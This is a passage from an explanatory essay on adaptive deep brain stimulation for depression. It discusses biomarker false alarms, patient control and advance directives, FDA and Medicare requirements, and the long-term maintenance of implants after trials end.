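How useful the signal is to her depends on how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a relapse begins in 2% of weeks, and that the signal worsens in 90% of those weeks and in 10% of all others. When the signal worsens, the chance that a relapse has begun is

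0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) ≈ 16%.

About five in six alarms would then be false. If a doctor raised the current after every alarm, most of the increases would be unnecessary, whereas an unnecessary phone call to the patient would do little harm. The signal is therefore better suited to deciding which patients to call than to setting the current.

Alagapan and colleagues say that researchers must confirm their findings in another group of patients before doctors use the signal this way. Alagapan's team analysed the signal after the trial, so they don't yet know how it should affect the timing of dose changes or when a doctor should add psychotherapy.

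No doctor can approve several hundred bursts of stimulation a day, so with a device like UCSF's she could only set the rules and review the results. Remote programming, which Abbott already offers for its stimulators, would let her do this more often. She may come to trust the signal over the patient. To guard against this, she could interview the patient and write down her own judgement before looking at the recording.

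### What patients want to control

There is little research on patients' wishes, especially for depression. Klein, Goering and colleagues (2016), in *Brain-computer interface-based control of closed-loop brain stimulation*, held a focus group and interviews with people from DBS trials for depression and OCD. Control over the device was one of four main themes, along with authenticity, relationships and consent. The study shows that control matters to patients, but it was too small to show how many would want a dial or a pause button.

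Patients with Parkinson's disease seem willing to let a device adjust itself. The Think Tank proceedings describe a European study of a stimulator that can run continuously or adapt to beta activity. When patients chose between the two modes without knowing which was which, 90% preferred the adaptive one. Only 16 people had received the device at that point, and they chose based on how they felt, not on whether they wanted to give up control.

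There are strong reasons to let a patient pause the device or lower its dose. She can refuse a drug at any time, and electrical current inside her brain is at least as personal. She may also notice flatness or agitation that no sensor detects. The technology is simple. For example, people with the NeuroPace device for epilepsy can suspend stimulation by holding a magnet over it.

The main argument against letting a patient switch off her own device is that depression can make treatment seem pointless. If she is starting to relapse, she might switch it off because she has lost hope, and then get worse. For someone with a history of suicidal impulses, less stimulation may be the more dangerous choice, though doctors tend to regard it as the cautious one. A reasonable compromise is a pause that takes effect immediately and alerts her doctor, who then contacts her. She should still be able to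 make the pause permanent.

Raising the dose is different, because stimulation may itself make the patient want more, as it seems to have done for the woman with the thalamic electrode. One solution is for the patient to record in advance how she wants her doctors to respond if she later asks for more. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast before he heard the Sirens.

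An advance instruction doesn't settle which of a patient's preferences should take priority. A woman who has been depressed since childhood may have little idea what she will want when she is well, and her instructions might reflect the illness. Writing them after several stable months would make more sense. If she later asks for a stronger current, her doctor could also ask people close to her how she seems.

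She should also have a say in what counts as success. Before surgery, she could name a few goals, such as cooking for her children or returning to part-time work, and agree on how to judge them. If she later drops a goal, she may have learned what matters to her, or the device may have made her content with less. Keeping a record of both the old and new goals lets her and her doctor discuss which happened. Researchers will still need common scales, because they can't easily compare a device that helped one person cook with one that helped another work.

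### What regulators and insurers require

Before testing an implant like these in the United States, a company needs an investigational device exemption from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which Alagapan's team had. To sell the device for depression, it would normally need premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices. The standard for approval is a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the intended patients. This standard does not specify a depression scale or require evidence on work, relationships or quality of life, but the FDA can ask for such evidence when it discusses a trial with a company.

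The FDA and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) define a clinical outcome in their shared glossary as one that reflects how a person feels, functions or survives. A depression score is therefore a clinical outcome, unlike gamma power. Because the definition requires only one of the three, a device could qualify by making patients feel better, without any evidence that they function better.

The evidence a company needs for its biomarker depends on the biomarker's role. If the signal only triggers stimulation, it is part of the device, and the company can seek approval by showing that the whole device helps patients, without showing that lowering the signal causes the benefit. If the company wants to use the signal as a surrogate endpoint, it needs evidence that a change in the signal predicts a real benefit. The FDA can also qualify a biomarker test for a stated use through a voluntary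 programme, Medical Device Development Tools.

The adaptive system that the FDA approved for Parkinson's disease in 2025 is a useful precedent. The primary outcome of its main trial was how long patients could move well each day without troublesome involuntary movements, as recorded in their diaries. The trial did not count lower beta activity as success. An equivalent for depression might be the number of days a patient could do what she had planned.

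Deep brain stimulation for severe OCD reached the US market in 2009 under a humanitarian exemption, which is easier to get because it requires only probable benefit. The exemption is limited to conditions that affect no more than 8,000 Americans a year, and treatment-resistant depression is far too common to qualify.

Insurers can require more evidence than the FDA does. Since 2019 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, has paid for vagus nerve stimulation in treatment-resistant depression only within approved studies, which must follow patients for at least a year. Medicare could set similar terms for brain implants and require results on daily functioning. This would delay access for some patients but produce evidence that a six-week comparison of depression scores cannot.

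### Who looks after the implant

A person may need her implant for decades after the trial ends. If a battery lasts ten years, someone who receives a device at 36 will need four replacements by age 80. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on research ethics, says sponsors and researchers should arrange in advance for participants to keep a treatment that has helped them. The Declaration is not US law, and the FDA's rules for device trials impose no general duty to pay for batteries, repairs or a specialist's time after a study closes.

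Companies can also fail or abandon a product. Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants after it had financial trouble, leaving more than 350 people with devices that might be impossible to repair. NeuroVista, which made an implant that warned people of epileptic seizures, ran out of money in 2013. One Australian participant, Rita Leggett, had hers removed although she badly wanted to keep it.

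The UCSF patients have some protection because their device is also sold for epilepsy, so its maker has a reason to keep producing parts. That doesn't guarantee anyone will maintain the depression settings. NIH grants help fund the trial, but grants expire, and a hospital without the original team may not know how to re-test the biomarker. Upgradable software, which Medtronic offers on its Percept implants, can keep a device useful for longer. But an update that changes how the implant processes its recordings could change the mood signal, so the team would need to check the signal against new ratings.

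Before surgery, the sponsor should say in writing who will pay for replacement batteries and follow-up, for how long, and what will happen if the company fails. This commitment should also cover removal, so that a patient who no longer wants the device doesn't have to pay for the surgery. Money held by an independent body would make the commitment more reliable. The patient's next doctor will also need the detection rule, the history of settings and the recordings.
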